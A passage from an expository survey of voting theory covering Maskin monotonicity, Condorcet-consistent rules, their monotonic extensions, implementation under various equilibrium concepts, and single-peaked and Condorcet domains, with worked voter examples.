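This rule can be more decisive at a cycle than at a profile with a clear majority favourite. In the cycle with groups of 35, 33 and 32 voters, it elects only a, because 67 voters prefer a to b and 68 prefer b to c. If instead 66 voters rank abc and 34 rank bca, it elects both a and b, although a is the Condorcet winner and nearly two thirds of the voters rank it first.

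Eyal Baharad and Shmuel Nitzan found in 2003 that the Borda count has the same unequivocal majority. If 67 of 100 voters rank *a* first among three alternatives, *a* gets at least 134 points and no rival can get more than 133. The Borda count isn't Maskin monotonic, so a rule can meet Amorós's bound without being monotonic.

Amorós correctly observed that the bound, n*, always exceeds two thirds of the electorate, since it is at least (2n + 1)/3. He also applied the two-thirds figure to n* − 1, the number of voters who must, at some profile, prefer the same other alternative to one of the winners, but that can be slightly too high. With three alternatives, n* − 1 is 66 when there are 100 voters and 3 when there are 5, both less than two thirds.

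The number n* had already appeared in a different problem. Say that y defeats x at level k if at least k voters prefer y to x. Joseph Greenberg had shown in 1979 that every profile has an undefeated alternative if and only if k is at least n*. The threshold is the same in both problems because electing all undefeated alternatives never violates Maskin monotonicity. This method can fail only when there are none to elect, and Greenberg's result rules that out once k reaches n*. In the published version of the paper (2009), Amorós concluded more generally that some Maskin monotonic rule elects only undefeated alternatives whenever there are any if and only if k is at least n*, which is almost always larger than Condorcet's bare majority.

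### Four voters and three alternatives

With four voters and three alternatives, the case that Yonta Mekuko and her co-authors left out, n* is 4 − 1 = 3, which is a bare majority. This is the only exception to Amorós's statement that n* always exceeds a bare majority.

In this case his rule elects every alternative that loses no majority contest. There is always at least one, since four voters with strict rankings can't form a majority cycle on three alternatives. A Condorcet winner wins alone, because every other alternative loses to it. Minimax chooses the same winners here, so it is Maskin monotonic for an electorate of this size. It also satisfies no veto power, as every Condorcet-consistent rule does with three or more voters, so it is Nash-implementable by Maskin's theorem.

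With four alternatives, Condorcet consistency and Maskin monotonicity conflict again. Suppose a wins when the ballots are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. The last three voters prefer d to a. If they all put d first, nothing rises above a, so Maskin monotonicity requires that a still win, but d is now the Condorcet winner. The same argument excludes b, c and d.

The case of four voters and three alternatives is also exceptional for plurality. Doğan and Koray (2014), in *Maskin-monotonic scoring rules*, studied rules that give alternatives points for their places in voters' rankings, with at least three voters and at least three alternatives. They excluded this case and showed that, in all others, none of these rules is Maskin monotonic unless the alternatives outnumber the voters. Plurality is monotonic in the excluded case because a winner always has at least two of the four first places. It keeps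 them if no alternative rises above it, so no rival can then have more than two.

When alternatives outnumber voters, a scoring rule is Maskin monotonic only if it gives the maximum score to so many ranking positions that at least one alternative always receives that score from every voter. With five voters and six alternatives, the only such rule is *antiplurality*, which here elects every alternative that nobody ranks last. Replacing a Condorcet-consistent rule with a scoring rule therefore seldom restores Maskin monotonicity, and when it does, the outcome depends little on which alternatives voters like best.

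### Adding winners until a rule is monotonic

Any rule becomes Maskin monotonic if it elects enough additional alternatives, since a rule that always elects every alternative is monotonic. In 1995 the economist Arunava Sen suggested measuring how far a rule falls short by the smallest enlargement that makes it monotonic. This *minimal monotonic extension* elects x at a profile P* whenever the original rule elects x at some profile P and no voter moves an alternative from below x to above it between P and P*. Any monotonic rule that elects all the original winners must also elect these alternatives. No further additions are needed, because two such changes of profile in a row amount to a single one.

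Thomson (1999), in *Monotonic extensions on economic domains*, applied this measure to rules for dividing goods. Some rules needed very few additional outcomes to become monotonic, but others needed so many that they no longer served their distributional purpose at all. Condorcet-consistent rules also vary widely in how many outcomes they need.

With three voters and three alternatives, Copeland's rule, the top cycle, minimax and Kemeny's rule all declare a three-way tie at the 12 cyclic profiles. In a cycle, each alternative is first on one ballot, second on another and last on the third, so for all four rules the extension elects every alternative that is first on at least one ballot and not last on both of the others. The other 204 of the 216 possible profiles have a Condorcet winner. The extension elects it alone at 60 of them and together with one other alternative at 144.

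The rules differ in larger electorates. Suppose 49 voters rank abc, 49 rank cab and 2 rank bca. Majorities prefer a to b by 98 to 2, b to c by 51 to 49, and c to a by 51 to 49. Copeland's rule and the top cycle count only the direction of each majority, so they elect all three. Now suppose the 49 voters with cab switch to abc, and the two with bca switch to bac. No voter has moved an alternative from below b to above it, so the Maskin-monotonic extension of either rule must still elect b, although 98 of the 100 voters now rank a first.

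Minimax needs a much smaller enlargement. Its winners always belong to Amorós's rule, which is already monotonic, so the extension of minimax never elects an alternative that Amorós's rule excludes. With 100 voters and three alternatives, an alternative that 67 voters rank first is still the only winner. Amorós's working paper gives n* as the unequivocal majority of the extension of every Condorcet-consistent rule, but Copeland's rule is a counterexample, and n* is only a lower limit. For a designer who intends to enlarge a Condorcet-consistent rule until it is implementable, minimax's smaller enlargement is a strong reason to start from a rule that takes the size of majorities into account.

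Özkal-Sanver, Pasin and Sanver (2015), in *Minimal Maskin Monotonic Extensions of Tournament Solutions*, characterised the minimal monotonic extensions of Condorcet-consistent rules that use only the direction of each majority. A *tournament* records which alternative wins each pairwise majority contest, with no ties. Monotonicity on tournaments requires a winner to keep winning as long as it keeps all its majority victories. The extensions of the top cycle and Copeland's rule are then easy to work out.

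| Rule | Alternatives its extension elects | If a beats b, c, d, e; b beats c, d, e; c beats d, e; d beats e |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | All that beat at least one other | a, b, c, d |
| Copeland | All that beat at least half of the others | a, b, c |

The first result holds because a single victory can put an alternative in the top cycle. If x beats only y, but y beats everything else, then x belongs to a cycle with all the others. Maskin monotonicity then requires x to win in every tournament where it still beats y. In the example, the extension of the top cycle excludes only e, even though a beats everything.

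Scoring rules must also be enlarged to satisfy Maskin monotonicity. *Minimal monotonic extensions of scoring rules* (Erdem and Sanver, 2005) gives upper and lower bounds for their extensions, and shows that the Borda count reaches the lower bound and plurality the upper one. The extension of plurality elects every alternative that at least n/m voters rank first, because the remaining first places could have been spread evenly enough among the other alternatives for it to win. In Borda's example with 21 electors and three candidates, the threshold is 7, so the extension elects a, with 8 first places, and b, with 7, but not the Condorcet winner c, with 6.

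### Weaker conditions that some Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy

In the proof that Condorcet consistency conflicts with Maskin monotonicity, if all three alternatives tie at the cycle, a voter swaps two of the tied winners and the third must remain a winner. Brandt proposed a variant, *set-monotonicity*, which requires the set of winners to stay the same when a voter moves a losing alternative down. Equivalently, the set must not change as long as no alternative rises above a winner on any ballot. Set-monotonicity imposes nothing at the three-way tie because there is no losing alternative to move.

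The top cycle satisfies set-monotonicity, as do two more selective relatives, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. So does the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and every candidate otherwise. For rules that always elect a single winner, set-monotonicity is the same as Maskin monotonicity. When ties are possible, neither condition implies the other.

Brandt extended Muller and Satterthwaite's link between monotonicity and strategy-proofness by proving that, with strict rankings, every set-monotonic rule is *Kelly-strategy-proof*, a property named after the economist Jerry Kelly. A rule has this property if no voter, by misreporting their ranking, can obtain a different set of winners in which every alternative is, for that voter, at least as good as every alternative in the original set. Voters who don't know how a tie will be broken can be sure that misreporting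 does no harm only if the new set meets this standard.

To see why, suppose a voter's lie changes the winners from X to Y and counts as a gain in this sense. Let m be the alternative in Y that the voter likes least. Consider a third ballot that first ranks m and everything the voter truly ranks above m, in the order of the false ballot, and then ranks the rest in the order of the true ballot.

- Compared with the true ballot, nothing has risen above a member of X, because all of X is at m or below. So the winners must be X.
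- Compared with the false ballot, nothing has risen above a member of Y, because all of Y is in the upper part. So the winners must be Y.

Since X and Y differ, the lie cannot exist. The top cycle has this protection, but Brandt calls it "very indecisive", and it can elect an alternative even when every voter prefers the same other alternative. Copeland's rule is more decisive but isn't Kelly-strategy-proof, so it can't be set-monotonic.

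*Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez, 2023) uses another weak form of Maskin monotonicity for rules that must break ties. If a voter rearranges only the alternatives above the winner, nothing the voter ranks below the winner may replace it. In the three-voter cycle, suppose the tie-break selects a and voter 2 changes bca to cba. The new winner is c, which voter 2 ranks above a, so the condition permits the change. Copeland's rule and minimax satisfy the condition if a fixed order of the alternatives, or one voter's ranking, settles their ties. Sequential majority voting, which puts the alternatives to a series of eliminating votes in a fixed order, can violate it.

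Even this weak condition conflicts with the mild requirement that voters never have reason to regret voting honestly. A voter who sees only the winner has such a reason if another ballot could not have led to a worse outcome and might have led to a better one. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that, with three or more voters and three or more alternatives, no single-winner rule can satisfy their condition, meet this requirement and be Condorcet-consistent. The only exception is again four voters and three alternatives.

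### When voters may be indifferent

If voters may rank alternatives equally, Maskin monotonicity rules out even majority voting between two alternatives. Suppose one voter prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and any others are indifferent. If a wins or ties and the first voter then becomes indifferent, a must still win or tie, because nobody has come to prefer b to a. But majority voting now elects b alone, by 1 to 0. If b wins or ties instead, the same contradiction arises when the second voter becomes indifferent.

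Yonta Mekuko and her co-authors avoid this problem with a weaker condition. It requires a winner x to stay a winner only if, for every other alternative y, everyone who strictly preferred x to y still does, and everyone who ranked them equally still ranks x at least as high as y. Majority voting on two alternatives satisfies this condition. So do Condorcet-consistent rules on domains where a Condorcet winner always exists, if an alternative that ties a pairwise contest counts as unbeaten.

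On the unrestricted domain, the weaker condition still conflicts with Condorcet consistency, and allowing indifference removes the exception for four voters. If a voter who ranks a, b and c equally joins the cycle abc, bca, cab, the majorities are still 2 to 1, and each swap in the original proof still creates a Condorcet winner. The 2021 paper allows indifference, so its result could have included four voters.

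Amorós also gave a short proof, for three or more voters, of Hurwicz and Schmeidler's result that Maskin monotonicity conflicts with efficiency once voters may be indifferent. Efficiency here forbids electing x when some voter prefers y to x and nobody prefers x to y. Let everyone rank a, b and c above any other alternatives, in the following way:

| Voter | Ranking of a, b and c |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, then b, then c |
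| 2 | b, then a, then c |
| 3 | c, then a and b equally |
| Any others | a, b and c equally |

If a wins and voter 1 then becomes indifferent between a and b, monotonicity keeps a among the winners. But voter 2 prefers b to a and nobody now prefers a to b, so efficiency excludes a. The same conflict arises if b wins and voter 2 becomes indifferent between a and b, because voter 1 prefers a to b and nobody now prefers b to a. It also arises if c wins and voter 3 becomes indifferent among all three, because voters 1 and 2 prefer a to c and nobody now prefers c to a. Efficiency already excludes every other alternative in the original profile, so no alternative can win. The conflict disappears if efficiency forbids electing x only when every voter strictly prefers the same other alternative to x.

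## Reaching Condorcet outcomes under other assumptions about voters, 1988 to 2022

Maskin's proof that monotonicity is necessary assumes that voters may settle in any Nash equilibrium, even one in which some messages look foolish. It also assumes that voters care only about who wins, and that the mechanism must produce exactly the winners the rule selects, each as the certain outcome of some equilibrium. From 1988, economists relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Some changes let a designer implement every Condorcet-consistent rule when there are three or more voters, but others help only rules that declare many ties.

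### A game in two stages

Suppose a designer knows that three voters have one of two profiles. The first is the majority cycle, where the designer breaks the tie in favour of a. In the second, voter 2 has swapped b and c, which makes c the Condorcet winner.

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | abc | bca | cab | a |
| P* | abc | cba | cab | c |

No alternative rises above a in any voter's ranking from P to P*, so no mechanism Nash-implements this rule. But a simple game produces the right result if voters think ahead. Voter 3 moves first and either accepts a or passes. If voter 3 passes, voter 2 chooses between b and c.

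At P, voter 2 would choose b. Voter 3 prefers a to b, and so accepts a. At P*, voter 2 would choose c, voter 3's favourite, so voter 3 passes and c wins.

The game still has a bad Nash equilibrium at P*, as Maskin's theorem implies it must. Voter 3 accepts a because voter 2 plans to choose b, and voter 2 loses nothing by this plan because it never has to be carried out. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes this outcome because it requires each player's plan to be a best response from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach. If voter 2's turn came at P*, voter 2 would choose c instead of b.

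John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 how much staged games can achieve, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen improved their result in 1990. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain, under Maskin monotonicity a winner x can stop winning only if a voter changes their mind about x, whereas a staged game can use a change of mind about any two alternatives, provided a chain of choices connects them to x. In the example, voter 2 has changed their mind about b and c, and voter 3's choice to accept a or risk b links that change to a. Voter 1 couldn't provide the link, because a is voter 1's favourite at P* and voter 1 would never pass. With three or more voters, a rule can be implemented if suitable chains exist and it satisfies no veto power.

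### Messages that can only hurt the sender

A message is *weakly dominated* if some other message never gives the voter a worse outcome and sometimes gives a better one. If voters 2 and 3 choose at the same time instead of in turn, voter 2's choice of b at P* is weakly dominated. Choosing c gives voter 2 a better outcome if voter 3 passes and the same outcome otherwise. If voters never send weakly dominated messages, the bad equilibrium disappears even without stages, and so does the equilibrium in which three voters who all prefer b vote for a.

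Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava proved in 1991 that this assumption removes almost every restriction on which rules a designer can implement. With three or more voters and strict rankings, a designer can implement in undominated equilibria any rule that satisfies no veto power. This includes every Condorcet-consistent rule, even one that breaks all ties to pick a single winner.

Their mechanism, in Maskin and Sjostrom's version, has each voter report their own ranking twice and name a number. In some cases the mechanism picks whichever of two alternatives the voter's second report ranks higher, so a false second report is dominated. In others it uses the first report in the same way. A higher number moves some decisions from the first report to the second. A voter whose first report is false always does at least as well by naming a higher number, so every message with a false first report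 is dominated.

But the message with the higher number is also dominated, by one with a still higher number, and so on without end, so a liar has no best lie. In 1992 Matthew Jackson proposed excluding such mechanisms by requiring that every dominated message be dominated by some undominated one. Economists have found mechanisms for dividing goods that meet this requirement, but there the designer can threaten to leave people with nothing, which isn't possible in an election.

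### Small doubts and the return of monotonicity

Both methods rely on voters being certain which profile holds. The game for P and P* adapts a two-player example from *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2002) that shows what happens when players are uncertain.

Suppose that voter 2 is almost sure of preferring c to b, but allows a tiny chance that the profile is P and that voter 3 knows it. Voter 3's strategy might then be to pass only at P. Against that strategy, voter 2's choice matters only at P, where b is the better choice. So b is no longer dominated, however small the doubt, and the equilibrium in which voter 3 accepts a at P* survives.

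Chung and Ely proved that no other mechanism avoids this. If voters have strict preferences, a single-winner rule can withstand arbitrarily small doubts of this kind in undominated equilibria only if it is Maskin monotonic. With three or more possible winners and an unrestricted domain, the only such rules are dictatorships. Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, extended the result to subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the two-stage game, if voter 2 did not expect voter 3 to pass, voter 2 may infer from the pass that voter 3 knows the profile is P, and so choose b. Voter 3 foresees this and accepts a.

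These doubts are about voters' own preferences. When voters know their own rankings and are unsure only about other people's, Chung and Ely regard robustness as "much less of a concern". In the small game, for example, a voter 2 who definitely prefers c to b will choose c whatever they believe about voter 3. The objection is therefore serious for elections if a ranking of candidates expresses a judgement about who would govern better, as Condorcet supposed, because few voters are certain of that. It matters less if a ranking expresses taste, which voters can be sure of.

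### How people play such games

A designer can't choose how voters will reason, an objection Maskin and Sjostrom raise against the whole family of results. They note that behaviour in experiments depends even on how the experimenter labels the strategies. Antonio Cabrales and Giovanni Ponti found that players who learn by adjusting gradually can also be led to the wrong equilibrium in mechanisms that rely on eliminating weakly dominated strategies. The two-stage game suggests how this can happen, since voter 2 never has occasion to discover that planning b is a mistake if voter 3 keeps accepting a.

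Vernon Smith reported in 1979 that, in repeated play, people who did not know one another's payoffs seemed more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium than people who did. This is awkward for implementation theory, which usually justifies Nash equilibrium by assuming that players know one another's payoffs.

Experiments on staged mechanisms have mostly concerned contracts, where the designer can use money. In a mechanism that Maskin and Sjostrom describe, two people each report the state of affairs. If the reports agree, the designer carries out the corresponding outcome. If they differ, one of the two pays a large fine and then chooses between two options that the designer has selected to reveal whose report was true. The other person receives a bonus if the choice confirms their own report and pays a fine if it doesn't. In theory both tell the truth, so nobody pays a fine.

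In a 2021 paper, Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening reported laboratory tests of mechanisms based on such fines. The fines provoked retaliation against people who had legitimately challenged a lie. When the researchers redesigned the mechanism to account for this retaliation, more people told the truth. Their subjects were parties to a contract, not voters, but the two-stage voting game also depends on voter 2 responding to voter 3's pass by choosing c rather than punishing voter 3.

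### Getting the right winner almost every time

Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Abreu and Sen in 1991, kept Nash equilibrium but relaxed the requirement for implementation. Under *virtual implementation*, the right outcome need only occur with a probability as close to one as the designer likes.

To see why this helps, return to P and P*. At P, let the designer aim for a lottery that elects a with probability 98 per cent and b and c with 1 per cent each. Compare a second lottery:

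| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at P | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Alternative | 98% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Voter 2 prefers the target lottery to the alternative under the ranking bca, but prefers the alternative under cba. Swapping b and c therefore raises the alternative above the target lottery, although it raised nothing above the certain election of a. As a result, Maskin monotonicity, applied to lotteries, no longer requires the target to win at P*.

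The device works for any change in any voter's ranking. If a voter comes to prefer y to z, moving a little probability from z to y produces a lottery that has risen above the target in that voter's ranking, provided the target gives z some probability. The no veto power condition isn't an obstacle either. Among lotteries that give every candidate some chance, no voter has a favourite, because the chance of the candidate they like best can always be raised. So with three or more voters who maximise expected utility, every rule that depends only on rankings is virtually implementable. Serrano therefore describes monotonicity as an extremely weak condition once designers may use chance and accept an approximation.

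Every alternative needs some probability of being chosen, so a candidate whom all the voters rank last might take office. A designer can make this less likely, but only by weakening the incentives. In the table, voter 2's incentive to object at P* is a gain of half a percentage point in the chance of c over b. If the designer cuts the error to one in a million, this gain shrinks too, but the theory still assumes that voter 2 acts on it. Voters must also believe that the authorities would honour the lottery if it elected the wrong person.

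### Voters with a slight preference for honesty

Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, changed the assumption about voters' preferences. A *partially honest* voter lies if lying leads to a better outcome, but strictly prefers to report the truth when doing so leads to an outcome at least as good.

If at least one of three or more voters is partially honest, every rule that satisfies no veto power is Nash-implementable, even if the designer doesn't know who that voter is. This includes every Condorcet-consistent rule.

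The mechanism is simpler than Maskin's. Each voter announces a profile, an alternative and a number. If all voters, or all but one, announce the same profile and the same alternative, and that alternative wins under that profile, it is the outcome. Otherwise, the voter with the highest number gets the alternative they announced. This would fail with ordinary voters, because every unanimous lie would be an equilibrium.

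Let the true profile be P*, where c should win, and suppose everyone announces the cycle P together with a. The outcome is a. A partially honest voter can switch to announcing P* without affecting the outcome, and prefers to, which rules out the unanimous lie as an equilibrium. One voter telling the truth while the other two lie is not an equilibrium either, because either liar could start the contest of numbers and win it, and would do so unless a were already their favourite. Only voter 1 has a as their favourite at P*, so at least one liar would deviate. If everyone announces P* and c, no one can change the outcome alone and everyone is already telling the truth, so this is an equilibrium.

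The theorem relies heavily on a very small motive. This is less of a weakness than it seems, because the mechanism ensures that voters lose nothing by being honest at the point where their honesty matters. Dutta and Sen also proved a version in which a specific voter is partially honest only with some arbitrarily small probability. In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux reached a similar conclusion for people who can support their reports with evidence. They found the condition that replaces Maskin monotonicity in that setting and showed that small preferences for honesty make every social choice function satisfy it.

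It matters which rankings the honest voter cares about reporting truthfully. The false announcement of P misdescribes only voter 2's ranking. If voter 1 cares only about reporting their own ranking truthfully, they have no reason to correct the announcement, and it can persist. In *Treading a fine line*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018) therefore examined Dutta and Sen's theorem under weaker kinds of honesty, in which each person cares about being truthful for only some comparisons in some people's rankings.

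### Equilibria that leave the winner to chance

When a rule declares a tie, Maskin's definition requires a separate equilibrium for each winner, in which that winner is certain. Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, dropped this requirement. They allowed *mixed* equilibria, in which players may choose their messages at random, and mechanisms that use chance. Each winner must have a positive probability in some equilibrium, and no equilibrium may give any probability to a loser.

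Suppose the rule is the top cycle, which elects a, b and c at P and c alone at P*. If all three voters announce P, the mechanism picks a, b or c at random with equal probability. A lone dissenter may name a winner x and an alternative that the dissenter ranks below x in the announced profile. If the draw picks x, the mechanism replaces it with that alternative with a fixed probability, say one half.

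- If P is the true profile, no such replacement helps the dissenter, so announcing P is an equilibrium.
- If P* is the true profile, voter 2 can ask for c in place of b, because the announced ranking bca puts c below b. The chance of b falls from 1/3 to 1/6 and the chance of c rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Voter 2 really prefers c to b, so announcing P is not an equilibrium.

Maskin's definition required some equilibrium at P to produce a for certain, and voter 2's change of mind about b and c gave no one a reason to leave that equilibrium. Here the lottery includes b and c as well as a, so the change of mind matters. As in Maskin's mechanism, a contest of numbers still resolves wider disagreement.

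For strict rankings, the condition that replaces Maskin monotonicity is:

If Lᵢ(x, P) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, P*) for every voter i and *every* x ∈ F(P), then F(P) ⊆ F(P*).

Maskin monotonicity requires a winner to remain a winner whenever nothing has risen above it. This condition, *weak set-monotonicity*, requires winners to remain winners only when nothing has risen above any of them. It is necessary, and together with no veto power it is sufficient when there are at least three voters. To see why it is necessary, suppose that nothing has risen above any winner. We can then choose utilities for the new profile so that each voter gets the same utility as before from every winner and no more than before from any other alternative. The old equilibrium gave only winners, so each voter's utility from it is unchanged, and no deviation has become more attractive. It is therefore still an equilibrium, and its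 outcomes must still be winners.

The top cycle meets the condition. If nothing rises above any of its members, each of them still beats every alternative outside, so the new top cycle lies within the old one. If the new one were smaller, its members would beat the old members that had dropped out. But those had lost no support, so they would have lost to the same alternatives before the change, and the old top cycle would not have been the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it.

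When the number of voters is odd, a Condorcet-consistent rule that is implementable in this way must declare a tie at every profile without a Condorcet winner. Suppose it elects x alone although x is not the Condorcet winner. Then some y beats x. If all the voters who prefer y to x move y to the top of their ballots, nothing rises above x, so weak set-monotonicity requires x to keep winning. But a majority now ranks y first, so Condorcet consistency requires y to win alone, which is a contradiction. Minimax and Kemeny's rule fail because they elect a alone in the cycle with groups of 35, 33 and 32 per cent. Mezzetti and Renou found that the Borda count and plurality also fail.

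### What set-monotonicity protects against

Brandt's set-monotonicity is stronger than Mezzetti and Renou's condition because it requires the set of winners to stay exactly the same, while theirs allows the set to grow. Every Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies set-monotonicity, such as the top cycle, the minimal covering set or the bipartisan set, is therefore implementable in mixed equilibria when there are three or more voters and no ties on the ballots. The bipartisan set is defined by a game in which two players each name an alternative, and the player whose alternative the majority prefers wins. The set contains the alternatives that the players name with positive probability in equilibrium.

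Brandt's proof that set-monotonic rules are Kelly-strategy-proof extends to groups of voters. Set-monotonic rules that depend only on the size of each majority also prevent voters from gaining, in Kelly's sense, by abstaining. Hervé Moulin had shown in 1988 that, with enough candidates and voters, a voter can sometimes get a better result by abstaining under every single-winner Condorcet-consistent rule.

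But by Kelly's standard, very few lies succeed, because every new winner must be at least as good for the voter as every old one. At the cycle, the top cycle elects a, b and c. If voter 2 reports cba instead of bca, it elects c alone. Voter 2 likes c more than a but less than b, so the two results are not comparable and the lie does not count as a gain. The guarantee is for voters who have no idea how officials will break the tie. Suppose instead that voter 2 knows a fair lottery will settle it, and values b at 10, c at 9 and a at 0. Voting honestly is then worth 19/3, about 6.3, and lying is worth 9.

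A rule can be Kelly-strategy-proof simply because it elects too many candidates. Voters can compare two sets only if the sets share at most one member. With ten candidates, any two results of a rule that always elects at least seven share at least four members, so the rule is Kelly-strategy-proof however badly it chooses. Brandt notes that his theorem fails if voters can compare slightly more pairs of sets, as they can under definitions that Peter Fishburn and Peter Gärdenfors proposed. Under Fishburn's definition, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority is both strategy-proof and efficient.

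Brandt proved that when voters may rank alternatives equally, no Condorcet-consistent rule is Kelly-strategy-proof if there are three or more alternatives and enough voters. His profile for three alternatives has nine voters. Three form the cycle, and for each alternative, two more voters rank it last and are indifferent between the other two.

Some alternative must win, and the profile is symmetrical, so suppose that b is among the winners. The two voters who are indifferent between a and c, and dislike b, can each pretend to rank acb. If both do so, a beats b by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 4, so a is the Condorcet winner. Suppose they change their ballots one at a time. If the first change removes b from the winners, the first voter has gained, since b was their worst alternative and they like the others equally. If b is still a winner after the first change, the second change makes a the only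 winner, and the second voter has gained. So at one of the two profiles a voter can manipulate the rule, even by Kelly's standard.

### Regret after an honest vote

The three-voter cycle also shows why voters who learn only the winner can regret an honest ballot, as Arribillaga and colleagues found for Condorcet-consistent rules that name one winner. Suppose the rule elects c, and voter 1, who ranks abc, learns only this. The other ballots may have been bca and cab, in which case reporting bac would have made b the Condorcet winner. Reporting bac could not have led to a worse outcome, because c is voter 1's last choice. Voter 1 therefore regrets voting honestly. If the rule instead elects a at the cycle, voter 2 has the same reason for regret, and if it elects b, voter 3 does.

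With more alternatives, c may not be voter 1's last choice, and swapping a and b might make the rule choose something worse. The weak form of monotonicity in Arribillaga and colleagues' impossibility theorem excludes this. The theorem's one exception is the case of four voters and three alternatives, for which they give a rule that works. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise chooses among the alternatives with the fewest last places.

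The theorem applies to minimax, Copeland's rule and four other well-known Condorcet-consistent rules. It leaves open whether a rule without the weak monotonicity property could do better. Sequential majority voting lacks the property, but it also fails when there are three or more voters.

The Borda count and plurality also give voters cause for regret when there are three or more voters, so giving up Condorcet's principle for either rule does not avoid the problem. Some other rules avoid regret. One elects the alternative whose lowest place on any ballot is highest, and another, antiplurality, elects the alternative with the fewest last places. Both are free of regret for any number of voters if one voter's ranking breaks ties. But they give little weight to majorities. If 99 voters rank abc and one ranks bca, both rules elect b.

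## Preferences that produce no majority cycles, 1948 to 2024

Condorcet consistency usually conflicts with the other conditions because of majority cycles. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a common pattern of preferences that rules cycles out. When voters' rankings follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner. A rule that elects this winner then satisfies Maskin monotonicity, contraction IIA and strategy-proofness.

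### Candidates on a line

Preferences are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be lined up so that, on each side of a voter's favourite, the voter likes candidates less the further away they are. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, use the American presidential election of 2000 as an example. From left to right, the candidates were Ralph Nader, Al Gore, George W. Bush and Pat Buchanan. A Gore supporter might put either Nader or Bush second, since they are on opposite sides of Gore, but would hardly put Buchanan above Bush. Only 8 of the 24 rankings of four candidates are single-peaked on a given line, because the last place must go to one of the two ends, the place above it to one of the ends of what remains, and so on.

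Suppose a, b, c and d stand in that order from left to right, and seven voters have these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | abcd |
| 1 | bcad |
| 3 | dcba |

Lining up the voters by their favourites gives a, a, a, b, d, d, d, so the middle voter likes b best. This voter and the three on the right prefer b to a. The same voter and the three on the left prefer b to both c and d. So b wins every contest by 4 to 3, although only one voter ranks it first.

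The argument works for any odd number of voters. Let m be the favourite of the median voter. Every voter whose favourite is m or further left prefers m to any candidate to the right of m, and these voters are more than half. The same reasoning applies to candidates to the left. With an even number of voters there are two middle voters, and neither of their favourites loses a contest.

A rule that asks voters for their favourites and elects the median one is also strategy-proof. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the result can change the result only by naming something to the right of it, which moves the result further from that favourite. Dasgupta and Maskin apply this to a public good that everyone pays for through an equal tax. Each citizen names a level, and the government supplies the median.

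### Condorcet domains

A *Condorcet domain* is a set of rankings from which any odd number of voters can choose their ballots without producing a majority cycle. *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* (Puppe and Slinko, 2024) surveys the many known examples besides single-peaked rankings. In 1966, Amartya Sen gave an exact test called *value restriction*. A set of rankings passes if, among any three alternatives, there is one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked rankings pass because, of any three alternatives on a line, no voter ranks the middle one last.

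To see why the test is exact, suppose majorities prefer a to b and b to c. Two majorities of the same electorate must share a voter, and that voter ranks abc. A cycle of a over b, b over c and c over a therefore requires at least one voter with each of the rankings abc, bca and cab. The reverse cycle requires acb, cba and bac. A set of rankings cannot produce either cycle if it lacks at least one ranking from each trio. Any two rankings from different trios have exactly one alternative in the same place, so leaving out abc and cba, for example, keeps b out of the middle. The nine ways of leaving out one ranking from each trio correspond to Sen's nine possible restrictions. No separate test is needed for longer cycles, because with an odd number of voters and no ties on the ballots, a longer majority cycle always contains a cycle of three.

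Polarised opinion, like moderate opinion, can prevent majority cycles. In the French presidential election of 2002, according to polls that Dasgupta and Maskin mention, nearly everybody ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either above or below both Lionel Jospin and Jacques Chirac. Three candidates pass Sen's test if there is one whom no voter ranks between the other two.

Condorcet domains contain only a small share of the possible rankings when there are many alternatives. Puppe and Slinko report that the largest domain for eight alternatives has 224 of the 40,320 possible rankings, a result that Charles Leedham-Green and colleagues obtained by computer.

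One can also restrict whole profiles instead of individual rankings, by admitting exactly those that have a Condorcet winner. Some authors also call this set the Condorcet domain, so we use the term *Condorcet profiles* for its members to avoid confusion. There are far more Condorcet profiles than profiles from any one Condorcet domain. With three voters and three alternatives, 204 of the 216 profiles have a Condorcet winner, while only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 are single-peaked on a given line.

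### Maskin monotonicity without cycles

On the Condorcet profiles, all Condorcet-consistent rules choose the same winner and the conflict with Maskin monotonicity disappears. Yonta Mekuko and colleagues give a short proof, in which voters may be indifferent and a candidate who ties a contest counts as unbeaten. Suppose x wins at profile P. Then, for each rival y, at least as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x. Now suppose the profile changes to P*, where everyone who preferred x to y still does, and no one who ranked them equally now prefers y. The number who prefer x to y cannot have fallen, and the number who prefer y to x cannot have risen, so x is still a Condorcet winner and must still win. By Maskin's theorem, the rule is then Nash-implementable if ballots contain no ties and there are at least three voters.

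The same authors characterised Condorcet-consistent rules on these profiles. Most of their conditions apply when x and y are moved to the top of every ballot without changing any voter's order between them. At least one of the two must then win, the names of voters and alternatives must not matter, and added support must help an alternative much as in May's theorem. These conditions produce majority rule between x and y.

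Two further conditions connect such two-way tests to the original profile. *Weak top consistency* requires an alternative that wins its test against every rival to be among the winners at the original profile. Maskin monotonicity implies the converse, because moving x and y to the top puts no new alternative above x. If x wins at the original profile, it must therefore also win its test against y. Weak top consistency thus ensures that the Condorcet winner wins, and Maskin monotonicity ensures that no other alternative wins with it.

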